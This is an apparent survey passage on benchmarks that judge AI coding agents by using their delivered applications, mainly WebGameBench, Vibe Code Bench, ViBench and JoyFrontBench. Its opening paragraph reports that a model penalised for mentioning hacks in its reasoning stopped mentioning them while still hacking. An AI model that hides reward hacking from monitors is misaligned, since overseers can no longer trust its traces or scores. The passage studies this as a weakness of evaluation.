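In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate. This suggests that the penalty caused the model's silence about hacks in the other run. The evidence is one small run, and a benchmark that only reads the traces of finished models puts no such pressure on them. Still, a benchmark's makers usually can't know whether a developer has trained a model against a similar judge. If one has, a judge that relies on the reasoning could give its highest scores to an agent that has learned not to mention its hacks.

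Commands and their output are harder to disguise, because tools, not the model, produce the output. They are the best evidence in a trace about the delivered software, but they show the software as it was when the agent ran the commands. For example, a trace may include a screenshot of Breakout restarting correctly after the last life, but if the agent then edited the collision code, the screenshot shows an earlier version of the game. If the game crashed on loading in the agent's last run and the agent changed nothing afterwards, the delivered game very probably crashes too.

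A trace can also show that an agent copied a solution, ignored an instruction about how to work, or never opened its game. These facts don't establish whether the game plays correctly, since an agent can write a working game without looking at it. If the agent never lost all its lives while testing, the trace doesn't show what happens when a player does.

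## The case for judging the delivered application

A person who asks for Breakout wants a game to play, and cares about the code or the agent's test runs only as far as they affect that game. By playing the game, a judge can observe what the score is meant to describe instead of inferring it from code or traces. For example, if a trace doesn't show what happens when the player loses the last life, the judge can open the game, lose the last life and look.

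*GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a game is a loop in which the player acts, the game updates and the player sees the consequences. Nobody can tell whether the enemies move or the player can reach the exit until someone runs the game.

Peng and colleagues had ten models write functions for existing applications, and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On the Python tasks, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 18.6 percent when the code only had to execute correctly, but 9.9 percent when a testing agent also had to use the application without finding a logical error. GPT-5 fell from 17.5 to 6.9 percent. Both models are old, but the drops show how often code that runs still has logical errors.

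WebGameBench applies the same idea to whole games that agents write from scratch.

### From a requirement to a verdict

Let $\sigma$ be the frozen requirement and $A$ the coding agent. The agent delivers an application $x = A(\sigma)$. The benchmark builds $x$, starts it on a server and obtains an address $u$ that opens in a browser. The judge $J$ then uses the application at $u$, compares it with $\sigma$ and returns one of three labels:

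$$J(u, \sigma) \in \{\text{EXCELLENT},\ \text{USABLE},\ \text{UNUSABLE}\}$$

The judge needs only the address of the running application, so the agent can structure its code and name its functions as it likes. E2EDev would fail the canvas tic-tac-toe game, but a judge who plays it has no reason to mark it down.

The requirement $\sigma$ appears twice because the agent builds from the same document that the judge later checks against. This avoids hidden requirements such as Pylint's `get_annotation`, although the agent and the judge may still interpret the same sentence differently.

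USABLE is a minimum standard. When You and colleagues had people review some of the games, they told the reviewers to call a game usable if the player could start it, use the main controls, get feedback from the rules, see the state or score change, and reach an ending. A game that froze halfway or decided wins and losses incorrectly was unusable. EXCELLENT is for games that satisfy the requirement much more fully.

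### Why games, and what a specification contains

Even a game as small as Breakout has to read the controls, position objects correctly, apply rules, keep score, recognise the end of the game and restart, and these parts have to work together. A fault in one of them usually shows on the screen within minutes. You et al. kept only games whose main loop needs no outside service and whose success or failure is visible in a browser.

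The ideas came from public game websites and from requests like those users make. Each idea was reduced to a seed, which keeps the playable concept but leaves out brand names, artwork, accounts, leaderboards and level files. A language model then expanded the seed into a full specification, with instructions to keep the core gameplay, add only what a minimal playable version needs, and avoid prescribing a technology. The model could not get clarification, so it had to resolve any ambiguity itself.

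Every specification follows the same template. The right-hand column below is an invented example for Breakout.

| Part of the specification | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Overview | The player clears a wall of bricks with a bouncing ball |
| Pages and flow | Start page, game page, results page, restart |
| Controls | Left and right arrows move the paddle; other keys do nothing |
| Objects | Paddle, ball, 40 bricks |
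| Rules and state changes | A broken brick adds 10 points; a missed ball costs one of three lives |
| Visual feedback | Score and lives stay visible; a message announces a win or loss |
| Technical limits | Runs in an ordinary browser without a remote service |
| Points to check | The game loads, responds to the arrows, updates the score, ends and restarts |

You et al. also broke each specification into separate observable statements, such as "The game shows a restart control after failure." Each of the 111 specifications contains 19 to 80 statements, with an average of 36. The researchers use these counts to describe the benchmark and check its coverage, not to calculate scores, so an agent that satisfies 30 of 36 statements does not score 30/36.

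### How the difficulty levels work

Before testing any agent, You and colleagues had a language model rate each specification on two scales. Structural scale, from S1 to S4, measures how many pages the application has and how deeply they nest. S1 means one or two pages, S2 means three to five in a simple sequence, and S4 means more than ten with deep nesting or separate areas for different kinds of user. Logical depth, from L1 to L4, measures how complex the application's rules are. An L1 application is almost static, L2 has roughly 5 to 15 acceptance criteria, and L3 has more than 15 or complicated branching between states. L4 requires complex algorithms, a full rule engine or synchronized sessions for several players.

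A fixed table turns the two ratings into a difficulty level:

| Difficulty | Combinations of ratings |
|---|---|
| D1 | S1 with L1 or L2; S2 with L1 |
| D2 | S2 with L2; S3 with L1 or L2; S4 with L1 |
| D3 | S1 or S2 with L3 or L4; S3 with L3; S4 with L2 |
| D4 | S3 with L4; S4 with L3 or L4 |

A Breakout game with a start page, a game page and a results page would be S2. If its specification had 20 acceptance criteria, it would be L3, and the table would rate it D3. Rules count for more than pages, which suits games because a chess program can fit on one page and still be hard to write.

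The benchmark has 12 games at D1, 21 at D2, 71 at D3 and 7 at D4. When the model rated the same specification repeatedly, about 90 percent of its ratings matched the most common one. This shows that the ratings are consistent but doesn't show that they are correct. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. You et al. place 80 games (72.1 percent) at L3 or L4, and their table lists all such games under D3 or D4, but those levels contain only 78 games.

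### What the judge does

The judge in the main experiments was GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's Codex CLI at its highest reasoning setting. It had up to two hours per game and no fixed limit on the number of actions. For the three models whose records You and colleagues counted, it averaged 31 to 35 turns per game. Its instructions set out this order of work:

1. Open the address in a real browser, using Playwright.
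2. Enter the game and play briefly to confirm that it loads, starts and reaches its main playable state.
3. Derive a list of checks from the specification and from what any playable game needs.
4. Carry out each check as a user would, before relying on the source code or logs.
5. Record the state before the action, the action itself, the visible result and any change in numbers such as the score.
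6. Mark each requirement as passed, failed or unverified.

To check the brick rule in the Breakout example, the judge would note 40 bricks and a score of 0, play until the ball broke a brick, and then check for 39 bricks and a score of 10. Without the starting score, a later score of 10 would prove little, because a faulty game might have started at 10.

The judge also has to compare where it clicked with where the game reacted. If the judge clicks the top-left square of a board and a piece appears one square to the right, the game has responded but fails the check. For a two-player game, the judge opens two separate sessions, because it needs to see both players' screens to check that a move in one appears correctly in the other.

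The judge may receive the source code and build logs, but its instructions let it use the code only to explain a failure, not to prove that a feature works. For example, a game might have correct code for drawing a card from a pile, while another object on the page covers the pile and blocks the player's clicks. The card-drawing function would look correct to the judge, but clicking the pile would reveal the fault, and the code could then help explain it.

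### Reaching rare situations

Some rules apply only in situations that take a long time to reach through ordinary play. Clearing four lines at once in Tetris requires a particular arrangement of blocks, and a farming game may reach its final accounts only after five game years. The judge may therefore change the running game's internal state to set up a rare situation, which You et al. call a "candidate precondition".

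Setting up the situation does not count as a check. The judge must confirm that the new state is visible on the page or can be read reliably from the running program, then perform the last step with real input. For a four-line clear, it could fill the bottom four rows except for one column, confirm that the board shows them, and drop the long piece into the gap with the keyboard. If it can't confirm the prepared state, it records that it could not set up the situation or that the item needs review, and does not fail the game on that requirement.

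Letting the judge set the game's state directly makes long games testable, but it weakens the claim that the judge is acting as a user, because a player would have to reach that state by playing. A judge that raises the score to just below the threshold for the next level can check whether crossing the threshold changes the level, but not whether an ordinary player would ever score that much. To check that, it also needs to play the game normally up to the threshold.

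### What the judge found in particular games

You et al. compared games by Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The clearest comparison is Breakout, where Kimi's version loaded and then failed. The judge could connect that failure to the physics code because it had access to both the game in the browser and the error that explained the failure.

The Tetris result is less clear-cut. The judge couldn't get stable evidence that Kimi's game was playable because of its mobile layout and touch controls. In Opus's version, the judge could still observe the board, falling pieces, score and controls. A person with a phone might have got further with Kimi's game, but a player who can't get the controls to work reliably also has good reason to reject it.

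In another Tetris-like game, human reviewers rarely got far enough in short sessions to test the rules for combinations and levels. The judge prepared boards with one or four lines ready to clear, a score close to the next threshold, and a new piece about to collide with the stack. It made the last move each time with the keyboard and confirmed that line clearing and combination scoring worked, but found that reaching the target score did not advance the level. A player would need some skill to discover this bug, and would probably blame the game's design before suspecting a fault.

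The UNO-style card game shows best why the judge needs to act on the visible page. Many of its rules apply only to particular hands, so the judge combined ordinary play with prepared hands and clicked the cards it could see. It found three faults:

- The game accepted illegal cards.
- It did not end immediately when a player had no cards left.
- A decorative layer covered the draw pile and blocked clicks on it.

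A fixed test could catch the first two by calling the function that plays a card. The draw pile is harder for a fixed test, because the drawing function would work if called directly. To catch that fault, the test would have to click the pile's position on the screen, so its author would have to know where each agent had put the pile.

A copy of Gold Miner, in which the player swings a hook to collect gold before time runs out, is a more awkward case for prepared states. The hook moved too fast for reliable progress, so most players would have given up before reaching the shop that follows a completed level. The judge used real clicks to confirm that the hook caught objects and that they had the right values, then prepared a completed level to inspect the shop. It found that the game still declared a loss when the countdown ended, even if the player had reached the target, and that items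 bought in the shop disappeared before the next level.

The tile-matching game Kimi built opened on a blank page. When the judge forced the program into its main scene, the board appeared, and some of the matching rules, scoring and move counting worked. You et al. call this mixed evidence. A developer can learn from it that the fault is in how the game starts, not in its rules, but a customer who opens the game still gets a blank page.

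The saved record of a block-and-word game by Kimi contained only a menu or final screen, with no gameplay in between. You et al. treat this as missing evidence and do not conclude that the game failed. In a simple maze game, the judge reached a visible victory in both models' versions, so the procedure can also confirm that a game works.

### The results

You and colleagues tested 12 coding agents in 14 configurations, because they ran two DeepSeek models both with and without extended reasoning. They report two rates. The usable rate counts every game labelled USABLE or EXCELLENT, and the excellent rate counts only the latter:

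$$R_{\text{use}} = \frac{n_{\text{exc}} + n_{\text{use}}}{n_{\text{scored}}}, \qquad R_{\text{exc}} = \frac{n_{\text{exc}}}{n_{\text{scored}}}$$

The denominators leave out a few games for which the judge returned no valid label. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate on both measures. Of its 104 scored games, 21 were excellent, 59 were usable and 24 were unusable.

| Configuration | Usable rate | Excellent rate |
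|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.9% | 20.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, with extended reasoning | 62.2% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, without it | 44.1% | 16.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 38.3% | 8.4% |

Opus 4.7 therefore delivered a playable game about three times in four, but only about a quarter of its playable games earned the top label. You et al. conclude that meeting the minimum is much easier than satisfying the whole requirement. The labels nearly guarantee the direction of this result, because every excellent game also counts as usable. The size of the gap is more informative, but it depends on a strict judge that often gave USABLE to games that human reviewers called EXCELLENT.

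The two DeepSeek-V4 Pro results show why it helps to report both rates. Extended reasoning raised the usable rate by 18 points, while the excellent rate fell by 3.6 points. The 3.6-point drop could easily be chance, so the reasoning seems to have turned broken games into playable ones without producing more excellent ones.

Difficulty had a large effect. The next table pools all 14 configurations and shows Opus 4.7 beside them.

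| Level | Games | Usable, all configurations | Usable rate | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 12 | 123 of 167 | 73.7% | 11 of 12 |
| D2 | 21 | 220 of 289 | 76.1% | 17 of 21 |
| D3 | 71 | 494 of 948 | 52.1% | 49 of 65 |
| D4 | 7 | 12 of 95 | 12.6% | 3 of 6 |

Results at D1 and D2 are practically the same, so the levels do little to separate the easier games by difficulty. Results drop much more at D3 and D4, and six of the 14 configurations delivered no usable D4 game. Part of the drop may come from the judge, because the rules that make a game D4, such as keeping several players' sessions in sync, are also hard to test.

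The mix of levels affects every overall score. Since 71 of the 111 games are D3, the usable rate mostly measures performance on compact games with complicated rules. You et al. chose games to cover different mechanics and did not try to match the proportions found online, so the usable rate of 76.9 percent does not estimate how often the agent would succeed with a randomly chosen browser game.

### Which differences are large enough to trust

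Opus 4.7 leads Opus 4.6 by 3.9 points. To see how much chance might contribute, treat the scored games as a sample of similar games that the benchmark could have included. The standard error, a measure of how far the rate would typically move from one such sample to another, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1 - \hat p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.769 \times 0.231}{104}} \approx 0.041$$

or about 4 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the same calculation for a model that answers half of 164 questions correctly, and also gets 4 points. For Opus 4.6, with 73 usable games out of 100, the standard error is 4.4 points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

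$$\sqrt{4.1^2 + 4.4^2} \approx 6.1 \text{ points}$$

The lead is well under one standard error. An approximate 95 percent interval runs from Opus 4.7 being 8 points worse to 16 points better.

The results aren't really independent, because both models built largely the same games. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* points out that a difference on identical questions is stronger evidence than the same difference on separate sets, since neither model can have drawn easier questions. Here, however, pairing the games cannot rescue the lead. Suppose the judge had scored both models on the same 100 games and found 77 and 73 usable. Only the games on which they differ help to separate them. In the case most favourable to Opus 4.7, it succeeded on all 73 of the other model's usable games and on four more. If the models were equally good, each of those four games would be as likely to go one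 way as the other, and all four would favour the same model with probability

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.125$$

That is above the usual 5 percent threshold. If each model succeeded on some games where the other failed, the evidence would be even weaker.

Larger differences are more reliable. Opus 4.7's 13-point lead over GPT-5.5 is about 2.2 standard errors by the unpaired calculation, and its lead over Kimi K2.5 is more than six standard errors. Six configurations score between 59.3 and 63.6 percent, so close together that their order means very little. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that researchers publish a standard error for each score, as well as the difference between each pair of models and the standard error of that difference. The main results table for WebGameBench includes none of these.

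At D4, there are too few attempts per model to compare models. Opus 4.7 produced three usable games in six attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent. Pooling the configurations gives 95 attempts, but all at the same seven games. If one game's specification is confusing, it lowers the result for every configuration.

### One attempt at each game

Each configuration built each game once, so part of each result is luck.

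Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run variation by running agents ten times each on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified without changing their settings. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which is supposed to make a model choose its most likely next word every time, did not remove the variation. Luck averages out less over fewer tasks. If tasks in a 104-task benchmark were as unpredictable as those in SWE-bench Verified, a standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks would become about 3.3 points over 104.

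The 4-point standard error already includes this variation, so adding the two would count it twice. Because of this variation, repeating the same 111 games could change the order of closely ranked agents.

A single game is a much weaker basis for comparing agents than the whole set. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of an agent program and a model 52 times each on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. The standard deviation between identical runs of a typical pairing was 0.0107, larger than the spread of 0.0095 between the pairings' averages. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. That task is very different from building a game, so the percentages don't carry over, but they are a good reason to read the Breakout comparison as an example of what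 a judge can catch rather than as proof that Kimi K2.5 can't build Breakout.

### Objections to a judge that explores

Luo and colleagues agree that benchmarks should judge games by playing them, but they object to making the judge work out how to play. A judge that has to explore each game may find the right controls in one and miss them in another, so the score partly depends on how well the judge explores. The specification reduces this problem by listing the controls and rules before the judge begins, but two judges could still try different moves and notice different faults.

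A judge that is free to explore the page can also respond to what it finds there, which a fixed procedure could not. This matters because every agent arranges its game differently, and faults such as the covered draw pile depend on that arrangement.

*GameASG-Bench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) objects that a single verdict of "playable" gives little evidence about which behaviour failed or why. This is a fair criticism of the usable rate. Two agents might both score 60 percent even though one's failed games don't start and the other's don't end correctly. The judge's reports are more informative, because each lists the core checks, the result for every requirement with its evidence, and anything the judge could not verify. Adding up these results across the benchmark would answer much of the objection, though the totals would depend on how the judge divided each specification into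 checks.

A different weakness comes from comparing an application's state before and after an action. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a Nanjing University benchmark of game rules, starts from the observation that a game can break its rules and still finish in a valid state. In Breakout, the ball might pass through one brick and break the one behind it, but the wall would still lose one brick and the score would still rise by 10. A judge comparing two screenshots would miss the error, though one watching closely could notice it. Even so, most unsuccessful submissions to GameLogicBench ran but got some of the required behaviour wrong, a kind of fault that checks on building and loading miss.

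### What the scores cover

The specifications deliberately leave out accounts, payments and leaderboards, so the results cannot show whether an agent could build an online shop. You and colleagues also acknowledge that prepared states cannot cover every long, random or multiplayer situation. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *GameXpert-Bench*, classify WebGameBench as a test of creating games that does not cover repairing them or improving them in response to later requests.

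Familiarity may help the agents too. Breakout, Tetris and card games have many public versions, and a model trained on their code has an advantage even if its training data never included WebGameBench's wording. Changing the score, controls or winning condition in the specification makes exact copying less useful, but the general design remains familiar.

The tested models are also out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced much newer models in November 2026. The May results are therefore weak evidence of what the best agents can do at the end of the year.

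GameASG-Bench offers a rough guide to the progress since then. On its 47 browser games, GPT-6 Astra passed every required check on 55.3 percent and Claude Opus 5 on 51.1 percent. These rates aren't directly comparable with Opus 4.7's 76.9 percent, because passing every required check is a stricter standard than being usable. DeepSeek-V4 Flash allows a better comparison because it was tested on both benchmarks. It scored 38.3 percent on GameASG-Bench, and its usable rate on WebGameBench was 62.7 percent with extended reasoning. The newer models beat it by 13 to 17 points on GameASG-Bench, so they would probably beat it on WebGameBench too, though 47 games are too few to estimate by how much.

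Some benchmarks already test agents on harder projects. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) treats it as established that agents can turn a prompt into a compact playable game. It requires them to build large 3D games without starter code or supplied artwork, and also evaluates whether the results are fun to play.

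## Other ways of testing a delivered application

WebGameBench gives the judge the same requirement that the agent built from and lets it decide what to check. Other benchmarks also score an application by using it, but they differ in what the agent sees, what the judge sees, what unit they score and what counts as a pass. In *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026), the judge follows written steps through business and consumer web applications. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) also uses steps written in advance, but counts only applications that are correct throughout. *JoyFrontBench* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies beforehand which parts of an application must work for it to be of any use.

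Two other benchmarks change the task itself. In *SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), agents get no written requirement and have to work out what to build by using an existing product. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), agents have to build another AI agent.

| Benchmark | The agent sees | The judge sees | Unit scored | Rule for passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGameBench | Full specification | Game and the same specification | Game | Judge labels it usable or excellent |
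| Vibe Code Bench | Short specification, required technologies | Application and written steps | Workflow | 90% of substeps in March 2026, all of them now |
| ViBench | Plain-language requirements | Application and written test plans | Whole application | Fully correct at the first attempt |
| JoyFrontBench | Full specification | Application, specification and hidden criteria | Whole application | Every core task passes |
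| SWE-Recreation | A running product, on screen only | Copy, original and hidden requirements | Requirement | No pass mark; credit from 0 to 1 |
| AgentSWE | Requirement and two example cases | Results on hidden cases and a rubric | Run on one hidden case | No pass mark; partial credit, or 0 for an invalid run |

### Vibe Code Bench

Vibe coding means describing software in ordinary language and having an AI write the code. Vals AI, a company that tests models, built Vibe Code Bench to measure how well this works for people who can't program. Its 100 specifications describe 24 applications for personal use (such as a habit tracker), 45 that someone starting a business might want (such as a service for reserving parking spaces), and 31 internal company tools (such as a system for approving purchases). All the scores below come from the test set, which contains half of the specifications.

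GPT-5 drafted each specification and its 6 to 23 workflows, and two product managers edited them. A workflow is a user task, and a substep is one action or check within it. The benchmark has 964 workflows and 10,131 substeps, about 10.5 per workflow. Workflows can test only what the specification states or what a qualified engineer would consider clearly implied by it.

One published example is Zeeter, a small social network for short text posts. Its specification limits posts to 280 characters, and one workflow tests this limit in six substeps. The judge signs up, tries to publish a 281-letter post, and checks that the application blocks it with a message about the length. It then enters 280 letters, publishes the post, and checks that it appears in the feed.

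Krishnan (2025), in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*, explains that Vals AI did not use unit tests because the prompt would have had to dictate the structure of the code, and would no longer have resembled what a real user asks for. The written test steps therefore describe what the user does, and a browsing agent finds the right controls, much as in WebGen-Bench. Testing an application at first cost 10 to 20 dollars, often more than building it, though Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) now reports about 2 dollars.

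The coding agent works in the OpenHands framework, with a terminal, a browser and up to five hours per application. It also has Supabase for databases and login, a test version of Stripe for payments, and MailHog, which catches outgoing emails so that the agent and the judge can read them. Of the 100 applications, 28 need email, payments or both. The instructions forbid faking either service and repeatedly tell the agent to test its work before submitting.

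Vibe Code Bench prescribes the main technologies, including React for the interface and Supabase for the data, because applications built in other ways varied too much to evaluate at scale. This makes it less open than WebGameBench, where the agent chooses its own tools, and means it doesn't test how well an agent works with other frameworks.

Scoring in the March 2026 study went as follows:

1. The evaluation software started the application and checked that it was reachable. If it wasn't, every workflow failed.
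2. For each workflow, Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened a new browser session and carried out the substeps, using at most 100 actions.
3. It marked each substep as passed or failed. The workflow passed if at least 90 percent of its substeps did.
4. The application's score was the share of its workflows that passed, and the benchmark score was the average over the 50 test applications.

If the judge ran out of time without returning a verdict, the workflow was marked as failed, so some of the judge's difficulties counted against the coding agent.

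### What went wrong in the applications

GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest score of 16 models, at 61.8 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 57.6 percent. Tran and colleagues report standard errors of 4.7 and 4.4 points for these scores, so the order of the top two could easily be due to chance. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning had the lowest score, at 1.2 percent.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 61.8 percent, but most of its applications passed nearly all of their workflows or failed nearly all of them, so the score doesn't describe a typical application. Even among the five best models, 12.8 percent of applications scored zero and only 8.8 percent scored 100. Among the five worst, 73.2 percent scored zero. Stronger models did better mainly because fewer of their applications failed completely.

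The design of the workflows helps explain this. All ten Zeeter workflows begin by creating a new account, which stops data from one workflow affecting another. A broken sign-up form therefore causes all ten to fail, even if posting, searching and following would work for a logged-in user.

Tran and colleagues sorted the failed workflows by cause, leaving out applications that never started:

| Cause | Share of failed workflows |
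|---|---|
| A feature in the specification was missing | 46.7% |
| Sign-up, login or user roles did not work | 20.4% |
| The application blocked an action it should have allowed | 14.8% |
| Something did not display, or a page was unreachable | 6.0% |
| The application stored wrong data or handled an operation wrongly | 1.9% |
| Other | 10.2% |

The blocked actions often came from badly configured database rules about which user may read or change which rows. The 1.9 percent for wrong data seems surprisingly low compared with WebGameBench, where faulty game rules were common. It is probably an underestimate, because a user who can't log in never reaches the page where the wrong data would appear.

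Outside services made the applications much harder to build. For a Stripe purchase to succeed, the application's server must open a checkout session, the browser must move to Stripe's page, the user must enter a test card and return, and the server must check with Stripe that the payment succeeded before updating the database.

| Services needed | Test applications | GPT-5.3-Codex | Average of all models |
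|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 71.3% | 34.2% |
| Email only | 4 | 55.0% | 23.2% |
| Stripe only | 2 | 12.5% | 10.6% |
| Both | 7 | 29.6% | 13.5% |

The drop from 71.3 to 29.6 percent is large, but it is based on seven applications, and an application that takes payments and sends emails is likely to be more complicated in other ways too. The 13 applications that use outside services lower GPT-5.3-Codex's overall score to 61.8 percent, from 71.3 percent on the applications without them.

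### Does testing in a browser help?

Across the 16 models, those that opened and tried out their applications more often tended to score higher. The average number of browser actions per application had a correlation of 0.72 with the score, and this correlation was the same after Tran and colleagues controlled for how long each model worked. The number of file edits had a correlation of only 0.09 with the score.

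The correlation is based on only sixteen models. Treating them as a sample from a larger population gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.90, so the relationship is probably real but could be much weaker or stronger than measured. Its cause is less certain. Models that build well may also be more likely to check their work, and a working application gives an agent more to click on than a blank page does. Three of the models (GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2) had to use the browser without vision, and all three scored below 25 percent, so part of the correlation may reflect whether a model could see the screen.

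### The scores in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Vals AI leaderboard with 83.52 percent, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 80.88 and Gemini 4 Neon with 80.23. These scores aren't directly comparable with March's 61.8 percent, because Vals AI now requires every substep to pass and has changed how it judges substeps. The improvement is still too large to dismiss, especially since the new pass rule is stricter.

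The top ten models are within about 7 points of each other. If the standard errors are similar to March's, the benchmark can no longer rank these models with much confidence. They differ more in cost. Claude Fable 5.2 cost $22.13 in model calls per application, while GPT-6.2 Sol scored 79.48 percent for $3.23, and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 74.64 percent for 58 cents. The five-hour limit no longer seems to matter for the leading model, which took 41 minutes on average.

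### How much the pass rule changes a score

Suppose a workflow has $n$ substeps, each succeeds with probability $p$ independently of the others, and the workflow passes with at most $k$ failures. Then

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} (1-p)^j\, p^{\,n-j}$$

The same software can have very different pass rates depending on how many substeps must succeed. If a workflow has ten substeps that each succeed independently 97 percent of the time, and all ten must succeed, it passes with probability $0.97^{10}$, or 74 percent. If nine are enough, workflows with exactly one failure also pass, which adds $10 \times 0.03 \times 0.97^9$, or 23 percentage points, for a total of 97 percent.

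A 90 percent rule is also uneven, because it permits no failure at all in a workflow with fewer than ten substeps:

| Substeps | Failures permitted by the 90% rule | Pass under the 90% rule | Pass if all must succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 83% | 83% |
| 9 | 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 10 | 1 | 97% | 74% |
| 20 | 2 | 98% | 54% |

Adding a tenth substep to a nine-step workflow raises its chance of passing by about 21 percentage points, even though the user has more to do. Seven of Zeeter's ten workflows have fewer than ten substeps, so the lenient and strict rules were identical for most of that application.

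Zeeter's workflows contain 80 substeps. If each substep succeeded independently 97 percent of the time, about 86 percent of the workflows would pass under the 90 percent rule and 79 percent under the strict one. All 80 substeps would succeed only 9 percent of the time ($0.97^{80}$). The same software could therefore score 97, 86, 79 or 9 percent, depending on the unit and the rule.

Real faults aren't independent. A broken sign-up form makes many substeps fail together, so for the same overall failure rate, the other applications have fewer faults. If 3 percent of applications failed completely and the rest were perfect, all these measures would give 97 percent. The applications in Vibe Code Bench lie somewhere between that case and fully independent faults, so the calculation shows how far apart the scores could be rather than the actual gap.

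Some tolerance can be useful when the test contains a mistake. For example, the seventh substep of Zeeter's published workflow for sorting the feed tells the judge to sign out of the first account when it is using the second. A sensible judge would sign out of whichever account is open, but one that follows the instruction literally might mark the substep as failed. The workflow could still pass under the 90 percent rule if the other nine substeps succeed.

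### ViBench and the fully correct application

ViBench comes from Replit, which sells a coding agent to people who don't program, and Georgian, an investment firm. They took applications that Replit's users had built, removed identifying details and wrote requirements in plain English. Unlike Vibe Code Bench, ViBench does not tell the agent which technologies to use.

People also wrote the test plans. Vaezipoor's *Vibe Check* gives examples such as booking an appointment, listing an item for sale and playing a round of Mafia, a party game with hidden roles. The judge starts with a test plan but no information about how the agent built the application.

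According to ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026), a summary of Replit's own account, ViBench's judge tests an application by writing Playwright code in a notebook. It can run a small piece of code, look at the result and decide what to write next, so it adapts its route through the application while following a scripted plan. Writing code also lets the judge do things that are awkward with clicks alone, such as cutting the application's network connection, preparing files or acting as several separate users.

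In the original study of nine models, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a fully correct result on the first try 46 percent of the time, and GPT-5.2 42 percent. No model with openly published weights exceeded 12 percent. These rates cover both new applications and additions to existing ones.

Vaezipoor reports that in a May 2026 run, where models built 24 applications from scratch, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.8 percent and GPT-5.5 passed 86.5 percent. The models had clearly improved, but the set of applications had also changed. The unit being scored may have changed too, since no whole number of applications out of 24 gives 87.8 percent.

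The two organizations have an interest in the results. Georgian has invested in Replit, and Replit runs ViBench about ten times a week to decide whether changes to its own agent are ready to release. Such repeated use can gradually overfit a product to the test. This overfitting is less of a concern when comparing models from other companies.

### JoyFrontBench and the parts that must work

Counting substeps gives each one equal weight. An online shop with a misaligned heading and one that loses every order could each fail one substep in ten, but only the first is usable. Requiring every substep to pass doesn't separate them either, because both shops would fail.

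Qiao and colleagues at the Chinese retailer JD.com deal with this by writing an acceptance contract for each application before any agent builds it. They interviewed more than 30 practitioners and turned their requests into 100 problems about front ends, the part of an application that runs in the user's browser. The agents invent sample data instead of connecting to a real database. The problems contain 764 tasks and 2,596 criteria.

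Each contract starts from the main thing a user wants to do. A criterion is mandatory if it checks a step that the user can't do without, or checks that the application has recorded the result correctly. A task with any mandatory criterion is a core task. If $A_t$ is the share of criteria that an application meets in core task $t$, then

$$t \text{ passes} \iff \text{all its mandatory criteria are met and } A_t \geq 0.8$$

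The application succeeds only if it runs and every core task passes in the same build.

The judge, GPT-5.5, must attach evidence, such as a screenshot or a recorded interaction, to each verdict. A separate program checks that the evidence exists and is of a suitable kind, and sends defective verdicts back for up to three rounds of further work. If a verdict still lacks support, the application gets zero for that criterion. Ordinary code then computes the scores, so the judge can't inflate the total.

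Five models running in OpenHands had an average task score of 87.7 percent, but only 51.5 percent of their applications succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest task score, at 90.5 percent, but only the third-highest success rate, at 55.7 percent. Qwen3.8 Max had the highest success rate, at 57.6 percent, although the top three success rates were less than two points apart.

One financial dashboard had a task score of 90.5 percent, an average that hid two faults. When the judge entered a negative amount for a transfer, the dashboard made it positive without warning and went on to the confirmation page. A valid transfer also did not update the budget shown elsewhere. Most users would want to know about either fault before trusting the dashboard with money, and the dashboard correctly fails the contract.

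The threshold is harder to justify. Another application, an animation of an octopus playing the drums, met all six mandatory criteria but failed because two core tasks scored 75 and 50 percent. It lost points partly because the arms did not taper naturally and the drums did not move in time with the sticks. A customer might well accept the animation and ask for changes.

The results also depend heavily on the threshold. On the 30 problems that Qiao and colleagues used to choose it, the average success rate was 58.2 percent with a threshold of 0.75, 50.9 percent with 0.80 and 44.9 percent with 0.90. This is largely because each task has few criteria. An application can miss one of four criteria and still reach 75 percent, but a task needs at least five criteria for an application to miss one and reach 80 percent. At the chosen threshold of 0.80, 86.6 percent of core tasks require the application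 to meet every criterion.

Qiao and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts on individual criteria with people's verdicts. They have not tested the claim that matters most for this design, which is that people would accept the same applications that pass the contracts.

Each model built every application three times. On average, 48.6 percent of the problems had both successes and failures across the three builds, and only 26.9 percent succeeded every time.

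### SWE-Recreation and the hidden requirement

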